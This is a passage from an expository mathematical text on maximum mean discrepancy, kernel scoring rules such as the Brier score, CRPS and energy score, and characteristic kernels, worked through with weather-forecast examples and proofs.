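The map from f to E f(X) is therefore linear, and |E f(X)| is at most a constant times ‖f‖. By the Riesz representation theorem, any such map on a Hilbert space is the inner product with some fixed element. If we call that element μ_P and take f = k(t, ·), the reproducing property gives μ_P(t) = E k(X, t).

For the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x) is always 1, so every distribution on the real line has an embedding. For the linear kernel, k(x, y) = xy, the condition requires E|X| to be finite, which excludes the Cauchy distribution. For the kernel (1 + xy)², it requires E(1 + X²) to be finite, so P must have a finite variance.

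Sriperumbudur and colleagues also show that the condition holds for every distribution only if the kernel is bounded. If k(x, x) is unbounded, we can choose outcomes x₁, x₂, … for which √k(xₙ, xₙ) exceeds n², and give each a probability proportional to 1/√k(xₙ, xₙ). This is possible because these reciprocals are smaller than 1/n² and so have a finite sum. Each outcome then contributes the same positive amount to E √k(X, X), which is therefore infinite.

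Even under a weaker condition, an unbounded kernel cannot embed every distribution. Liu and colleagues prove that P has an embedding exactly when every function in the RKHS has a finite mean under P. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that the RKHS of an unbounded kernel contains an unbounded function, which has no finite mean under some distributions. Much of the theory therefore covers only bounded kernels.

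### Three formulas for the MMD

Let X be a draw from P and Y a draw from Q, and suppose that both distributions have embeddings. The name "maximum mean discrepancy" comes from the definition

MMD(P, Q) = the largest value of E f(X) − E f(Y) over all f in the RKHS with ‖f‖ ≤ 1.

Each f is a test of whether P and Q differ, and the MMD is the largest difference that any of these tests gives. The norm of f must be limited because doubling f would double the difference. Other distances have the same form but use different sets of functions. According to Sriperumbudur and colleagues, functions whose slope is at most 1 give the Wasserstein distance, and functions with values between −1 and 1 give twice the total variation distance as defined here.

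For most sets of functions, finding the largest difference is a hard optimisation problem. In an RKHS the mean embedding solves it. The difference in means is ⟨f, μ_P⟩ − ⟨f, μ_Q⟩ = ⟨f, μ_P − μ_Q⟩, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is at most ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖ when ‖f‖ ≤ 1. If the two embeddings differ, the function

f = (μ_P − μ_Q)/‖μ_P − μ_Q‖

has norm 1 and reaches this bound. Hence

MMD(P, Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖.

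The function that reaches the maximum is called the witness function. It tends to be positive where P puts more probability than Q and negative where Q puts more.

To get a formula without functions or norms, we square the distance and expand it:

‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² = ⟨μ_P, μ_P⟩ + ⟨μ_Q, μ_Q⟩ − 2⟨μ_P, μ_Q⟩.

Since ⟨f, μ_P⟩ = E f(X), the last inner product is E μ_Q(X) = E k(X, Y), with X and Y independent. The other two work the same way. If X′ is a second independent draw from P and Y′ a second independent draw from Q, then

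MMD²(P, Q) = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2E k(X, Y).

The squared MMD is therefore the average similarity within P plus the average similarity within Q, minus twice the average similarity between them. It requires only averages of the kernel, which we can estimate from samples. The formula works for any outcomes that have a kernel, including texts and graphs, which may have no useful density or CDF.

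For the three kinds of weather, the formula becomes Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)(pⱼ − qⱼ)k(xᵢ, xⱼ). Suppose P has probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If Q is P with 0.2 of the probability moved from dry to showery, the squared MMD is 0.04 and the MMD is 0.2. If the 0.2 is moved from dry to very wet instead, the squared MMD is 0.08 and the MMD is 0.28. Total variation is 0.2 in both cases because it doesn't depend on how similar the outcomes are.

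If Q is P with some probability moved from dry to showery, the witness function is 0.5 for dry and −0.5 for both showery and very wet. It is negative for very wet, even though P and Q give that outcome the same probability, because very wet is similar to showery, which is more probable under Q, and not at all similar to dry.

### Two normal distributions

Let k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2) be the Gaussian kernel, and let P = N(0, 1) and Q = N(m, 1), where N(m, v) is the normal distribution with mean m and variance v. The difference between two independent draws, each from P or Q, is normal with variance 2. Its mean is 0 if both draws come from the same distribution, and −m if the first comes from P and the second from Q.

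If D is normal with mean a and variance 2, completing the square in the integral gives

E exp(−D²/2) = (1/√3) exp(−a²/6).

The two average similarities within the distributions are therefore both 1/√3, and the average similarity between them is (1/√3) exp(−m²/6). This gives

MMD²(P, Q) = (2/√3)(1 − exp(−m²/6)).

| Difference in means, m | MMD | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
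| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 1.00 |

For small m, the MMD is roughly 0.44m. As m grows, it levels off just below 1.075, because once the distributions hardly overlap, moving them further apart barely changes the similarity between them.

*A Dictionary of Closed-Form Kernel Mean Embeddings* (Briol, Gessner and colleagues, 2025) lists embeddings for many pairs of kernels and distributions. For the Gaussian kernel and N(m, 1), the embedding is (1/√2) exp(−(t − m)²/4), a bell-shaped curve wider than the density. The witness function for m = 1 is the m = 0 curve minus the m = 1 curve, divided by 0.42. It peaks at about 0.69 near t = −0.95, crosses zero at t = 0.5, and falls to a minimum of about −0.69 near t = 1.95. It approaches zero far from both means.

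The size of the MMD also depends on the kernel's length-scale, ℓ, which sets how far apart two outcomes can be and still count as similar. With the kernel exp(−(x − y)²/(2ℓ²)), the formulas of Briol and colleagues lead to

MMD²(P, Q) = (2ℓ/√(ℓ² + 2))(1 − exp(−m²/(2(ℓ² + 2)))).

For m = 1, the MMD is 0.18 when ℓ = 0.1, 0.42 when ℓ = 1, and 0.10 when ℓ = 10. An MMD of 0.2 therefore has no clear meaning unless we know the kernel.

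A result of Sriperumbudur and colleagues helps explain this dependence. The squared MMD is a constant times ∫ (p̃(x) − q̃(x))² dx, where p̃ and q̃ are the densities of draws from the two distributions after adding independent normal noise with variance ℓ²/2. If ℓ is large, the noise hides most of the difference between the distributions. If ℓ is small, the noisy densities are almost the original ones, so the squared MMD is nearly proportional to ∫ (p(x) − q(x))² dx, the divergence of the quadratic score. For m = 1 and ℓ = 0.1, the squared MMD divided by the constant is 0.124, while the divergence of the quadratic score is 0.125. Unlike the quadratic score, the MMD also works for point masses, because the noise gives them densities.

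### Different distributions at distance zero

The MMD can be zero for two different distributions. For example, if the kernel is a positive constant C, the three averages give C + C − 2C = 0, so every pair of distributions is at distance zero. For the same reason, adding a positive constant to any kernel leaves its MMD unchanged.

For the linear kernel xy, the average similarity between independent draws is the product of their means. If P and Q have means m_P and m_Q,

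MMD²(P, Q) = m_P² + m_Q² − 2m_P m_Q = (m_P − m_Q)².

The MMD is therefore |m_P − m_Q|, which is zero for N(0, 1) and N(0, 4), although the second has twice the standard deviation. The RKHS of this kernel contains only the functions f(x) = ax, and each of them has mean zero under both distributions. The squared error of the forecast mean has the same weakness, since its divergence is (m_P − m_Q)², the square of this MMD. With the Gaussian kernel and ℓ = 1, the MMD between the same two distributions is 0.31.

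The kernel (1 + xy)² adds information about the second moment, the average of the squared outcome. Expanding it gives

MMD²(P, Q) = 2(m_P − m_Q)² + (E X² − E Y²)².

This is zero whenever the means and variances agree. For example, suppose P is N(0, 1) and Q is a fair coin toss with outcomes −1 and +1. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so their MMD is zero. Apart from a change of units, these are the two temperature forecasts that received the same Dawid–Sebastiani score. The Gaussian kernel with ℓ = 1 gives them an MMD of 0.21.

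Raising the power lets the kernel distinguish more distributions, but never all of them. The MMD for (1 + xy)ᵖ is zero exactly when the first p moments agree. The kernel (1 + xy)³ also gives zero for N(0, 1) and the coin, because both have a third moment of 0. The kernel (1 + xy)⁴ separates them, since their fourth moments are 3 and 1, and the MMD is then 2. But it gives zero for N(0, 1) and the distribution with probability 2/3 on 0 and 1/6 on each of −√3 and √3, which has the same first five moments as N(0, 1). For every p, some distribution on finitely many points has the same first p moments as N(0, 1), so the MMD between them is zero.

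Whether these failures matter depends on which distributions we compare, just as strict propriety depends on the class of distributions considered. For rain coded as 0 or 1, the linear kernel gives a distance of |p − q| between distributions with rain probabilities p and q, which is zero only when the probabilities are equal. The kernel (1 + xy)² distinguishes all normal distributions, because the mean and variance determine a normal distribution. Muandet and colleagues note that some applications do not need to distinguish every pair. For example, a program that predicts a label from the distribution of one patient's measurements may work well with a kernel that keeps only the relevant features.

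For every kernel, the MMD is a pseudometric on the distributions that have mean embeddings, because it is the distance between their embeddings. As Steinwart and Ziegel note, it is a metric exactly when different distributions have different embeddings. A bounded kernel is called characteristic if this holds for all distributions. The remaining problem is to determine which kernels are characteristic.

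## Kernel scores and their link to MMD

The MMD compares two distributions, whereas a scoring rule compares a distribution with a single outcome. We can get from one to the other by treating the outcome y as a distribution, the point mass at y. If X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast P, the squared MMD between P and this point mass is

E k(X, X′) + k(y, y) − 2E k(X, y).

The forecaster cannot affect k(y, y). Dropping it and halving the rest gives the kernel score,

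S_k(P, y) = −E k(X, y) + ½E k(X, X′).

The term −E k(X, y) rewards a forecast for putting probability on outcomes similar to y. The term ½E k(X, X′) penalises a narrow forecast, because two draws from it tend to be similar.

The earlier forecast gives probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to dry, showery and very wet weather. Its mean embedding has the values 0.65, 0.65 and 0.35, and the average similarity between two draws from it is 0.59. Its score is therefore −0.65 + 0.295 = −0.355 on a dry or showery day and −0.055 on a very wet one.

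Without the penalty for concentration, the score would be improper. Suppose this forecast is true. Its expected score without the penalty is −0.59, but a forecast that dry weather is certain gets −0.65, which is better because lower scores are better. With the penalty, the true forecast gets −0.295 and the false one gets −0.15, which is worse.

### The divergence is half the squared MMD

A theorem of Steinwart and Ziegel links kernel scores to the MMD. Let X and X′ be independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ independent draws from Q. Suppose that E √k(X, X) and E √k(Y, Y) are finite. Then every expectation below is also finite, because |k(x, y)| is at most √k(x, x) √k(y, y).

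Averaging the score of P over outcomes drawn from Q gives

S_k(P, Q) = −E k(X, Y) + ½E k(X, X′).

If the forecast is Q itself, this becomes

S_k(Q, Q) = −E k(Y, Y′) + ½E k(Y, Y′) = −½E k(Y, Y′).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

d(P, Q) = ½E k(X, X′) + ½E k(Y, Y′) − E k(X, Y) = ½MMD²(P, Q).

A squared distance is never negative, so every kernel score is proper. A kernel score is strictly proper exactly when different distributions have different embeddings. For a bounded kernel and the class of all distributions, this means the kernel is characteristic.

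In the weather example, let Q be P with 0.2 of the probability moved from dry to showery. If Q is the true distribution, the expected score is −0.295 for the forecast P and −0.315 for the forecast Q. The difference is 0.02, half the squared MMD between P and Q, which is 0.04.

Gneiting and Raftery had already proved that such scores are proper when the kernel is continuous, but Steinwart and Ziegel's proof does not need continuity. Masnadi-Shirazi (2017), in *Strictly Proper Kernel Scoring Rules and Divergences*, credits a 2015 paper by Zawadzki and Lahaie with showing that the divergence is equivalent to the MMD. However, Masnadi-Shirazi uses "kernel score" for a different and more complicated construction.

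The identity also implies that fitting a model by minimising its squared MMD to a sample gives the same model as minimising the average kernel score on that sample.

### The Brier score

The simplest kernel for categories is k(x, y) = 1 if x and y are the same category and 0 otherwise. Then E k(X, y) is the forecast probability of the category that occurred, p_y, and E k(X, X′) is the probability that two draws agree, Σ pᵢ². The kernel score is

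S_k(P, y) = −p_y + ½ Σ pᵢ².

Brier's original score is Σ pᵢ² − 2p_y + 1, which equals 2S_k + 1. The two scores are therefore equivalent, and the squared MMD is Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)².

The MMD must be squared to give a proper score. Between a rain forecast p and an outcome y, the unsquared MMD is √2 |p − y|, a multiple of the absolute error, which is improper.

### The CRPS

The CRPS uses a distance between outcomes instead of a similarity. If we replace k(x, y) by −|x − y|, the kernel score becomes

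E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|.

This equals the integral ∫ (F(t) − 1{y ≤ t})² dt, which we can show by writing |x − y| as the length of the set of thresholds t for which exactly one of x and y is at most t.

For a threshold below y, exactly one of X and y is at most t when X ≤ t, which has probability F(t). For a threshold at or above y, the probability is 1 − F(t). Hence

E|X − y| = ∫ F(t) dt over t < y, plus ∫ (1 − F(t)) dt over t ≥ y.

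For two independent draws X and X′, the probability that exactly one is at most t is 2F(t)(1 − F(t)), so

½E|X − X′| = ∫ F(t)(1 − F(t)) dt.

After subtraction, the integrand is F − F(1 − F) = F² below y and (1 − F) − F(1 − F) = (1 − F)² from y upwards. In both cases this equals (F(t) − 1{y ≤ t})², as required. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (Bach, Baptista and colleagues, 2024) gives essentially this proof.

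The two forms differ for distributions without a finite mean. The integral gives a finite CRPS for a Cauchy forecast, but E|X − y| and E|X − X′| are both infinite, so the expectation form is undefined.

For the standard normal forecast N(0, 1) and the outcome y = 0, E|X| is √(2/π), about 0.798. The difference between two draws is normal with variance 2, so E|X − X′| is 2/√π, about 1.128. The CRPS is therefore 0.798 − 0.564 = 0.234. More generally, for a normal forecast with mean m and standard deviation s, it is

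s[2φ(z) + z(2Φ(z) − 1) − 1/√π], where z = (y − m)/s,

and φ and Φ are the density and CDF of N(0, 1). With the forecast N(0, 1), an outcome of 1 scores 0.602 and an outcome of 2 scores 1.453.

The divergence between N(0, 1) and N(1, 1) can be calculated in the same way. The difference between a draw from each is normal with variance 2 and mean 1 or −1, depending on the order of subtraction, and its average absolute value is 1.399. Subtracting half of 1.128 for each distribution leaves 0.271. If outcomes follow N(1, 1), the expected CRPS is therefore 0.564 for a forecast of N(1, 1) and 0.835 for a forecast of N(0, 1).

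Gneiting and Raftery point out that the CRPS has the same unit as the outcome and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a point mass, so it can be used to compare probabilistic forecasts with point forecasts. Suppose noon temperatures are normal with mean 15 °C and standard deviation 3 °C. Forecasting this distribution gives an expected CRPS of 1.69 °C, while forecasting only the value 15 °C gives 2.39 °C.

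Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies every CRPS by 1.8, so the ranking of forecasts doesn't change. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that, up to a constant factor, the CRPS is the only kernel score on the real line that is multiplied by the same factor as the data when the unit changes and stays the same when the zero point moves.

### Conditionally negative definite functions

The proof that kernel scores are proper does not yet cover the CRPS, because −|x − y| is not a kernel. If it were, −|x − x| would be the squared length of the vector that represents x. This is 0 for every x, so every inner product would also be 0, but −|x − y| is negative whenever x ≠ y.

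A weaker condition is enough, because a divergence compares two distributions. It weights each outcome by the difference between its probabilities under P and Q, and these differences add up to zero. A symmetric function ρ(x, y) is conditionally negative definite if

Σ cᵢcⱼρ(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ 0, summed over all i and j,

for every finite list of outcomes and all weights cᵢ that add up to zero. Gneiting and Raftery call such a function a "negative definite kernel", and papers on energy distance say that it has "negative type".

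The distance |x − y| satisfies this condition. For a fixed threshold t, let aᵢ be 1 if xᵢ ≤ t and 0 otherwise. Then (aᵢ − aⱼ)² is 1 when the threshold separates xᵢ from xⱼ and 0 otherwise, so integrating it over t gives |xᵢ − xⱼ|. When we expand Σ cᵢcⱼ(aᵢ − aⱼ)², the terms with aᵢ² and aⱼ² vanish because the weights add up to zero. This leaves −2(Σ cᵢaᵢ)², which is never positive, so its integral over t, Σ cᵢcⱼ|xᵢ − xⱼ|, is never positive either.

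We can turn any conditionally negative definite function with ρ(x, x) = 0 into a kernel by choosing a reference outcome z and setting

k(x, y) = ρ(x, z) + ρ(y, z) − ρ(x, y).

The kernel k is positive definite because, for any weights c₁, …, cₙ on the points x₁, …, xₙ, giving z the weight −(c₁ + … + cₙ) makes the n + 1 weights add up to zero, and the condition on ρ then becomes −Σ cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ 0. If ρ(x, y) = |x − y| and z = 0, then k(x, y) is twice the smaller of |x| and |y| when x and y have the same sign, and 0 otherwise.

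Inserting this kernel into the definition of the kernel score gives

S_k(P, y) = E ρ(X, y) − ½E ρ(X, X′) − ρ(y, z),

provided that E ρ(X, z) is finite. The last term depends only on the outcome, so the score built from the distance ρ is equivalent to a kernel score and is therefore proper.

### Energy distance

With the same kernel, the squared MMD is

2E ρ(X, Y) − E ρ(X, X′) − E ρ(Y, Y′).

The reference outcome z cancels, so its choice does not matter. Statisticians call this quantity the energy distance, although Bach and colleagues use the name for its square root. Székely and Rizzo and, independently, Baringhaus and Franz introduced it in 2004 for the Euclidean distance between vectors and used it to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. For numbers and ρ(x, y) = |x − y|, counting thresholds shows that this quantity equals 2∫ (F(t) − G(t))² dt, twice the divergence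 of the CRPS.

Machine-learning researchers were using the MMD for the same kind of test, but for several years nobody had established how the two were related. In *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013) explain that the link was hard to find because the standard theory covered kernels that depend only on x − y, and it does not apply to the weights in distance-based statistics. They used kernels that also depend on where x and y lie relative to z, and proved that every energy distance of this kind is a squared MMD, up to a constant factor.

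The converse also holds. Given a kernel k, define

ρ(x, y) = ½k(x, x) + ½k(y, y) − k(x, y).

If k is bounded, the energy distance built from ρ equals the squared MMD of k, because the terms k(x, x) and k(y, y) cancel. For the Gaussian kernel, ρ(x, y) = 1 − exp(−(x − y)²/2), which never exceeds 1. The Gaussian kernel score is therefore almost the same for a large error as for a very large one, while the CRPS differs clearly between them. The table gives the divergences between N(0, 1) and N(m, 1).

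| Difference in means, m | CRPS divergence | Gaussian kernel score divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.025 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0.271 | 0.089 |
| 3 | 1.889 | 0.449 |
| 10 | 8.872 | 0.577 |

Sejdinovic and colleagues recall a classical result that also gives a geometric explanation. A symmetric function that is zero when x = y and positive otherwise is conditionally negative definite exactly when it is the squared distance between vectors that represent x and y. For |x − y|, the vector for x is the step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at x. Two such functions differ by 1 between x and y and are equal elsewhere, so their squared distance is |x − y|. Averaging the step functions over draws from P gives the CDF of P, so the CDF acts as a mean embedding, and ∫ (F(t) − G(t))² dt is the squared distance between two embeddings. Waghmare and Ziegel show that the divergence of every kernel score has this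 form, with other vectors in place of the step functions.

### The energy score

For outcomes that are vectors, such as the temperatures in several towns, the energy score is

ES(P, y) = E‖X − y‖^β − ½E‖X − X′‖^β,

where ‖x‖ is the Euclidean length of x. With β = 1 and a single number as the outcome, it is the CRPS.

The squared distance ‖x − y‖² is conditionally negative definite by a classical result. Sejdinovic and colleagues note that raising such a function to a power between 0 and 1 preserves this property, so the energy score is proper for every β between 0 and 2.

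Its strict propriety for β below 2 follows from a formula for the divergence that Bach and colleagues quote. The characteristic function of P is f_P(u) = E exp(i⟨u, X⟩), and no two distributions have the same one. For vectors with n components, the divergence is a positive constant times

∫ |f_P(u) − f_Q(u)|² / ‖u‖^(n+β) du.

The weight 1/‖u‖^(n+β) is positive everywhere, so the integral is zero only if the characteristic functions agree, and hence only if P = Q.

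The scoring rule is not strictly proper at β = 2 and is improper at β = 3, as a small example shows. Suppose the outcome is always 0, but the forecast gives probability one half to each of −1 and 1. The correct forecast scores 0. For the false forecast, E|X|^β is 1 and E|X − X′|^β is half of 2^β, so its score is 1 − 2^(β−2). With β = 1 this is 0.5, so the false forecast is worse. With β = 2 it is 0 and the forecasts tie, because the score is then the squared error of the forecast mean. With β = 3 it is −1, so the false forecast scores better than the correct one.

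Adding up the CRPS of each component is simpler than the energy score, but it ignores how the components depend on each other. Suppose two towns are always both one degree warmer than usual or both one degree colder, with equal probability. One forecaster predicts exactly this. Another gives each town the correct probabilities but treats the towns as independent. The sum of the two CRPS values has the same expectation for both forecasters, because they give each town the same probabilities. Under the energy score with β = 1, the second forecaster's expected score is worse by 0.146.

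### Kernel scores that are not strictly proper

A conditionally negative definite function guarantees a proper score but not a strictly proper one. For the score to be strictly proper, the energy distance must be zero only when the distributions are equal, a condition called strong negative type. According to *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019), a metric meets this condition exactly when the kernel built from it is characteristic, among distributions with the necessary finite averages.

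The angle between two wind directions is a natural distance that fails this condition. Gneiting and Raftery use it in place of |x − y| in a version of the CRPS for directions, which they prove is proper. Suppose one forecast gives probability one half each to north and south, and another gives one half each to east and west. A draw from one forecast is always 90 degrees from a draw from the other. Two draws from the same forecast are equally likely to be 0 or 180 degrees apart, so they also average 90 degrees. The divergence is therefore 90 − 45 − 45 = 0, and the score cannot distinguish the two forecasts even with unlimited data.

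The variogram score, which Scheuerer and Hamill proposed in 2015, fails to detect a different kind of error. It compares the observed differences between the components of a vector with the average differences under the forecast. If a forecast is five degrees too warm for every town, the differences between towns are unaffected, and so is the score. Waghmare and Ziegel list it as a kernel score that is proper but not strictly proper.

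### Symmetry

The MMD between P and Q does not depend on their order, so every kernel score has a symmetric divergence. Forecasting P when Q is true worsens the expected score by as much as forecasting Q when P is true. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that, under certain conditions, no other proper scores have this property.

For rain, this is Savage's result that a symmetric score divergence must be a multiple of (p − q)². To prove it, suppose the entropy H is twice differentiable. By the tangent formulas, the divergence is d(p, q) = H(p) + (q − p)H′(p) − H(q). Setting it equal to d(q, p) gives

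2(H(q) − H(p)) = (q − p)(H′(p) + H′(q)).

Differentiating with respect to q gives

H′(q) − H′(p) = (q − p)H″(q).

If we write this equation for p = 0 and p = 1 and subtract, we get H″(q) = H′(1) − H′(0). The second derivative is therefore constant, so H is quadratic, and the score is equivalent to the Brier score if it is strictly proper.

For general outcomes, the theorem requires a regular proper score and a class that contains every point mass. The supergradients of the entropy must also be continuous in the sense that their averages do not jump at the start as P moves in a straight line towards another distribution. Then the divergence is symmetric if and only if the score is a kernel score, up to an added function of the outcome alone. The proof again shows that the entropy is quadratic, which here means that it is the average of some function of two independent draws from P, plus a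 term linear in P.

The point masses are needed to recover this function. If the score comes from a distance ρ with ρ(x, x) = 0, the divergence between the point masses at x and y is ρ(x, y). For the CRPS, it is |x − y|. The divergences between point masses therefore determine the divergence between any two forecasts.

The quadratic score for densities shows that this condition matters. Its divergence, ∫ (p(x) − q(x))² dx, is symmetric, but Waghmare and Ziegel prove that it is not a kernel score. The theorem does not apply because point masses have no densities. A kernel for this score would have to be zero whenever x ≠ y but integrate to 1 over y, which no ordinary function can do. Gaussian kernels with small length-scales only approximate such a kernel.

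The logarithmic score is not a kernel score, because its divergence, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is not symmetric. The divergence of a kernel score depends only on the difference between P and Q, so forecasting a 0 chance of rain when the true chance is 0.01 gives the same divergence as forecasting 0.50 when the true chance is 0.51. Under the log score, the first error gives an infinite divergence and the second a tiny one.

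## Characteristic kernels

A characteristic kernel is a bounded kernel whose MMD is zero only between equal distributions. The name resembles that of the characteristic function, f_P(u) = E exp(i⟨u, X⟩), which also determines a distribution. According to Muandet and colleagues, Fukumizu and others introduced such kernels in 2004.

The definition involves every pair of distributions, so we cannot check it one pair at a time and need a condition on the kernel itself.

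### Signed measures

A signed measure is like a distribution, except that it can give an event a negative amount and its total mass can be any finite number. The difference ν = P − Q between two distributions is a signed measure of total mass zero, because P and Q both give the set of all outcomes probability 1. In terms of ν, the squared MMD is

MMD²(P, Q) = ∬ k(x, y) dν(x) dν(y).

Sriperumbudur and colleagues proved that a bounded kernel is characteristic exactly when this double integral is positive for every nonzero signed measure of total mass zero. The condition is sufficient because P − Q is such a measure whenever P ≠ Q, so the MMD between P and Q is positive.

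For the converse, suppose the double integral is zero for some nonzero ν of total mass zero. We can split ν into a positive part and a negative part that are concentrated on disjoint sets and have the same mass, α. Dividing each part by α gives two different distributions. Their squared MMD is the double integral divided by α², which is zero, so the kernel is not characteristic. The proof also shows that every bounded kernel that is not characteristic assigns distance zero to some pair of distributions whose total variation distance is 1, the largest possible.

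### Finitely many outcomes

With n outcomes, ν is a list of weights c₁, …, cₙ that add up to zero, and the condition is that Σ cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) is positive unless every weight is zero. The last weight is minus the sum of the others, so we can eliminate it. This leaves n − 1 free weights and a smaller matrix with entries

k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − k(xᵢ, xₙ) − k(xₙ, xⱼ) + k(xₙ, xₙ).

The kernel is characteristic exactly when all eigenvalues of this matrix are positive. For the earlier kernel on dry, showery and very wet weather, the matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Its eigenvalues are about 2.62 and 0.38, so the kernel is characteristic.

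A characteristic kernel need not be strictly positive definite, which would require a positive sum for all nonzero weights and not only for those that add up to zero. On three outcomes, let k(x, y) be 2/3 if x = y and −1/3 otherwise. This is the kernel of the Brier score, which is 1 for equal outcomes and 0 for different ones, minus 1/3. Then

Σ cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) = c₁² + c₂² + c₃² − (c₁ + c₂ + c₃)²/3.

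This sum is never negative, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so k is a kernel. With all three weights equal to 1, the sum is 3 − 3 = 0, so k is not strictly positive definite. But if the weights add up to zero, the last term is zero and the sum is positive unless every weight is zero, so k is characteristic. Its squared MMD is Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)², the same as for the Brier kernel.

We can picture the three outcomes under this kernel as vectors of equal length in a plane, 120 degrees apart, whose tips form an equilateral triangle. The mean embedding of a forecast is the average of the corners, weighted by the forecast probabilities. Each point in the triangle comes from only one set of probabilities, so the embedding determines the forecast. A kernel that placed four outcomes at the corners of a square would not be characteristic, because the centre is the midpoint of both diagonals, so two different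 forecasts would have the same embedding.

### The frequency test

The Gaussian kernel and many others on ℝᵈ depend only on the difference between the outcomes, so that k(x, y) = ψ(x − y). Such kernels are called translation-invariant. Bochner's theorem states that a continuous function ψ gives a kernel exactly when it is a mixture of waves,

ψ(t) = ∫ cos⟨u, t⟩ dΛ(u),

where Λ gives nonnegative weight to each set of frequencies u, has finite total weight, and treats u and −u alike.

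Each wave is itself a kernel. In one dimension,

cos(u(x − y)) = cos(ux) cos(uy) + sin(ux) sin(uy),

which is the inner product of the features (cos ux, sin ux) and (cos uy, sin uy). Its squared MMD is therefore the squared difference in the average of cos(uX) plus the squared difference in the average of sin(uX). These averages are the real and imaginary parts of the characteristic function, so the squared MMD of the wave is |f_P(u) − f_Q(u)|². The squared MMD of a mixture of kernels is the same mixture of their squared MMDs, so

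MMD²(P, Q) = ∫ |f_P(u) − f_Q(u)|² dΛ(u).

The support of Λ is the set of frequencies u for which every ball around u has positive weight. Sriperumbudur and colleagues proved that a bounded, continuous, translation-invariant kernel on ℝᵈ is characteristic if and only if the support of Λ is all of ℝᵈ.

To see that full support is sufficient, suppose P ≠ Q. Their characteristic functions then differ at some frequency. Characteristic functions are continuous, so these two also differ throughout a small ball around that frequency. Under full support, the ball has positive weight, so the MMD is positive.

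To see that full support is necessary, suppose that Λ gives no weight to some ball of frequencies. We can shrink the ball so that it excludes 0, and by symmetry Λ gives no weight to its mirror image either. Choose a smooth, symmetric function that is nonzero only inside these two balls, and let g be its Fourier transform. The integral of g is zero because the function is zero at frequency 0, and g decays faster than any inverse power of the distance from the origin. Now take a density q with heavier tails, such as a Cauchy density, and add a multiple of g small enough to keep the sum nonnegative. The sum is another density whose characteristic function differs from that of q only at frequencies where Λ has no weight. The MMD between the two densities is therefore zero.

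The table applies the test to kernels on the real line, with t = x − y.

| Kernel | Weight at frequency u | Support | Characteristic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, exp(−t²/2) | exp(−u²/2)/√(2π) | all of ℝ | yes |
| Laplace, exp(−\|t\|) | 1/(π(1 + u²)) | all of ℝ | yes |
| Matérn, smoothness s, length-scale ℓ | proportional to (2s/ℓ² + u²)^(−s−1/2) | all of ℝ | yes |
| Triangle, 1 − \|t\| up to \|t\| = 1, then 0 | (1 − cos u)/(πu²) | all of ℝ | yes |
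| Sinc, sin(t)/t | 1/2 for \|u\| ≤ 1, otherwise 0 | from −1 to 1 | no |
| Cosine, cos t | 1/2 at each of −1 and 1 | −1 and 1 | no |

Changing the length-scale of the Gaussian kernel stretches or compresses its weight without leaving a gap, so the kernel is characteristic at every length-scale. The triangle kernel's weight is zero only at isolated points (2π, 4π and so on), and every interval around them has positive weight, so this kernel is characteristic too. Sriperumbudur and colleagues proved more generally that every nonzero, continuous, translation-invariant kernel on ℝᵈ that is zero beyond some distance is characteristic. This holds because the weight of such a kernel is an analytic function, which cannot be zero on a whole ball without being zero everywhere. These kernels also save computation, because most pairs of outcomes in a large sample may have a similarity of exactly zero.

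### Two densities that the sinc kernel cannot separate

Sriperumbudur and colleagues illustrate the sinc kernel's failure by adding a ripple to a Cauchy density. Another pair needs less calculation. Let

q(x) = (1 − cos x)/(πx²) and p(x) = q(x)(1 + cos 3x).

The characteristic function of q is a triangle, equal to 1 − |u| for |u| ≤ 1 and zero elsewhere. Multiplying q by cos 3x produces two half-height copies of this triangle, centred at frequencies −3 and 3. Both copies are zero at frequency 0, so p integrates to 1 like q, and p is nonnegative because 1 + cos 3x is. The characteristic functions of p and q therefore differ only at frequencies between 2 and 4 in absolute value. The sinc kernel has no weight at these frequencies, so the MMD between p and q is zero.

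Yet the two densities look very different. At x = 0, p is twice as high as q, and at x = π/3, p is zero while q is about 0.145. Their total variation distance is 1/π, or about 0.32. The Gaussian kernel in the table gives an MMD of 0.046 between them. The Laplace kernel, whose weight falls more slowly at high frequencies, gives 0.104.

Whether a kernel is characteristic depends on the class of distributions, as strict propriety does. If a distribution is confined to a bounded interval, its characteristic function is analytic. Two such functions that agree between −1 and 1 must agree everywhere, so the sinc kernel separates all distributions on a bounded interval. The cosine kernel fails even on bounded intervals. For example, it gives distance zero between the point masses at 0 and 2π. Sriperumbudur and colleagues think that guarantees for restricted classes are usually of little use in statistics,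 because it is hard to check whether the unknown distributions belong to the class.

### The exponent of the energy score

The energy score uses the distance |x − y|^β, which is unbounded, so Bochner's theorem does not apply. A similar formula does. For β strictly between 0 and 2,

|t|^β = C ∫ (1 − cos ut)/|u|^(1+β) du,

where C is a positive constant that depends on β. To prove this, substitute v = u|t|. The factor |t|^β then comes out of the integral, leaving a number that does not depend on t.

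This number is finite only for the stated exponents. When u is near zero, 1 − cos u is about u²/2, so the integrand behaves like |u|^(1−β), whose integral near zero is finite only if β < 2. For large |u|, 1 − cos u oscillates around 1, so the integral there is finite only if β > 0.

The waves now contribute to the divergence just as they did to the squared MMD, which gives

d(P, Q) = ½C ∫ |f_P(u) − f_Q(u)|²/|u|^(1+β) du

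for distributions with a finite average of |X|^β. This is the one-dimensional case of the formula that earlier showed the energy score to be strictly proper.

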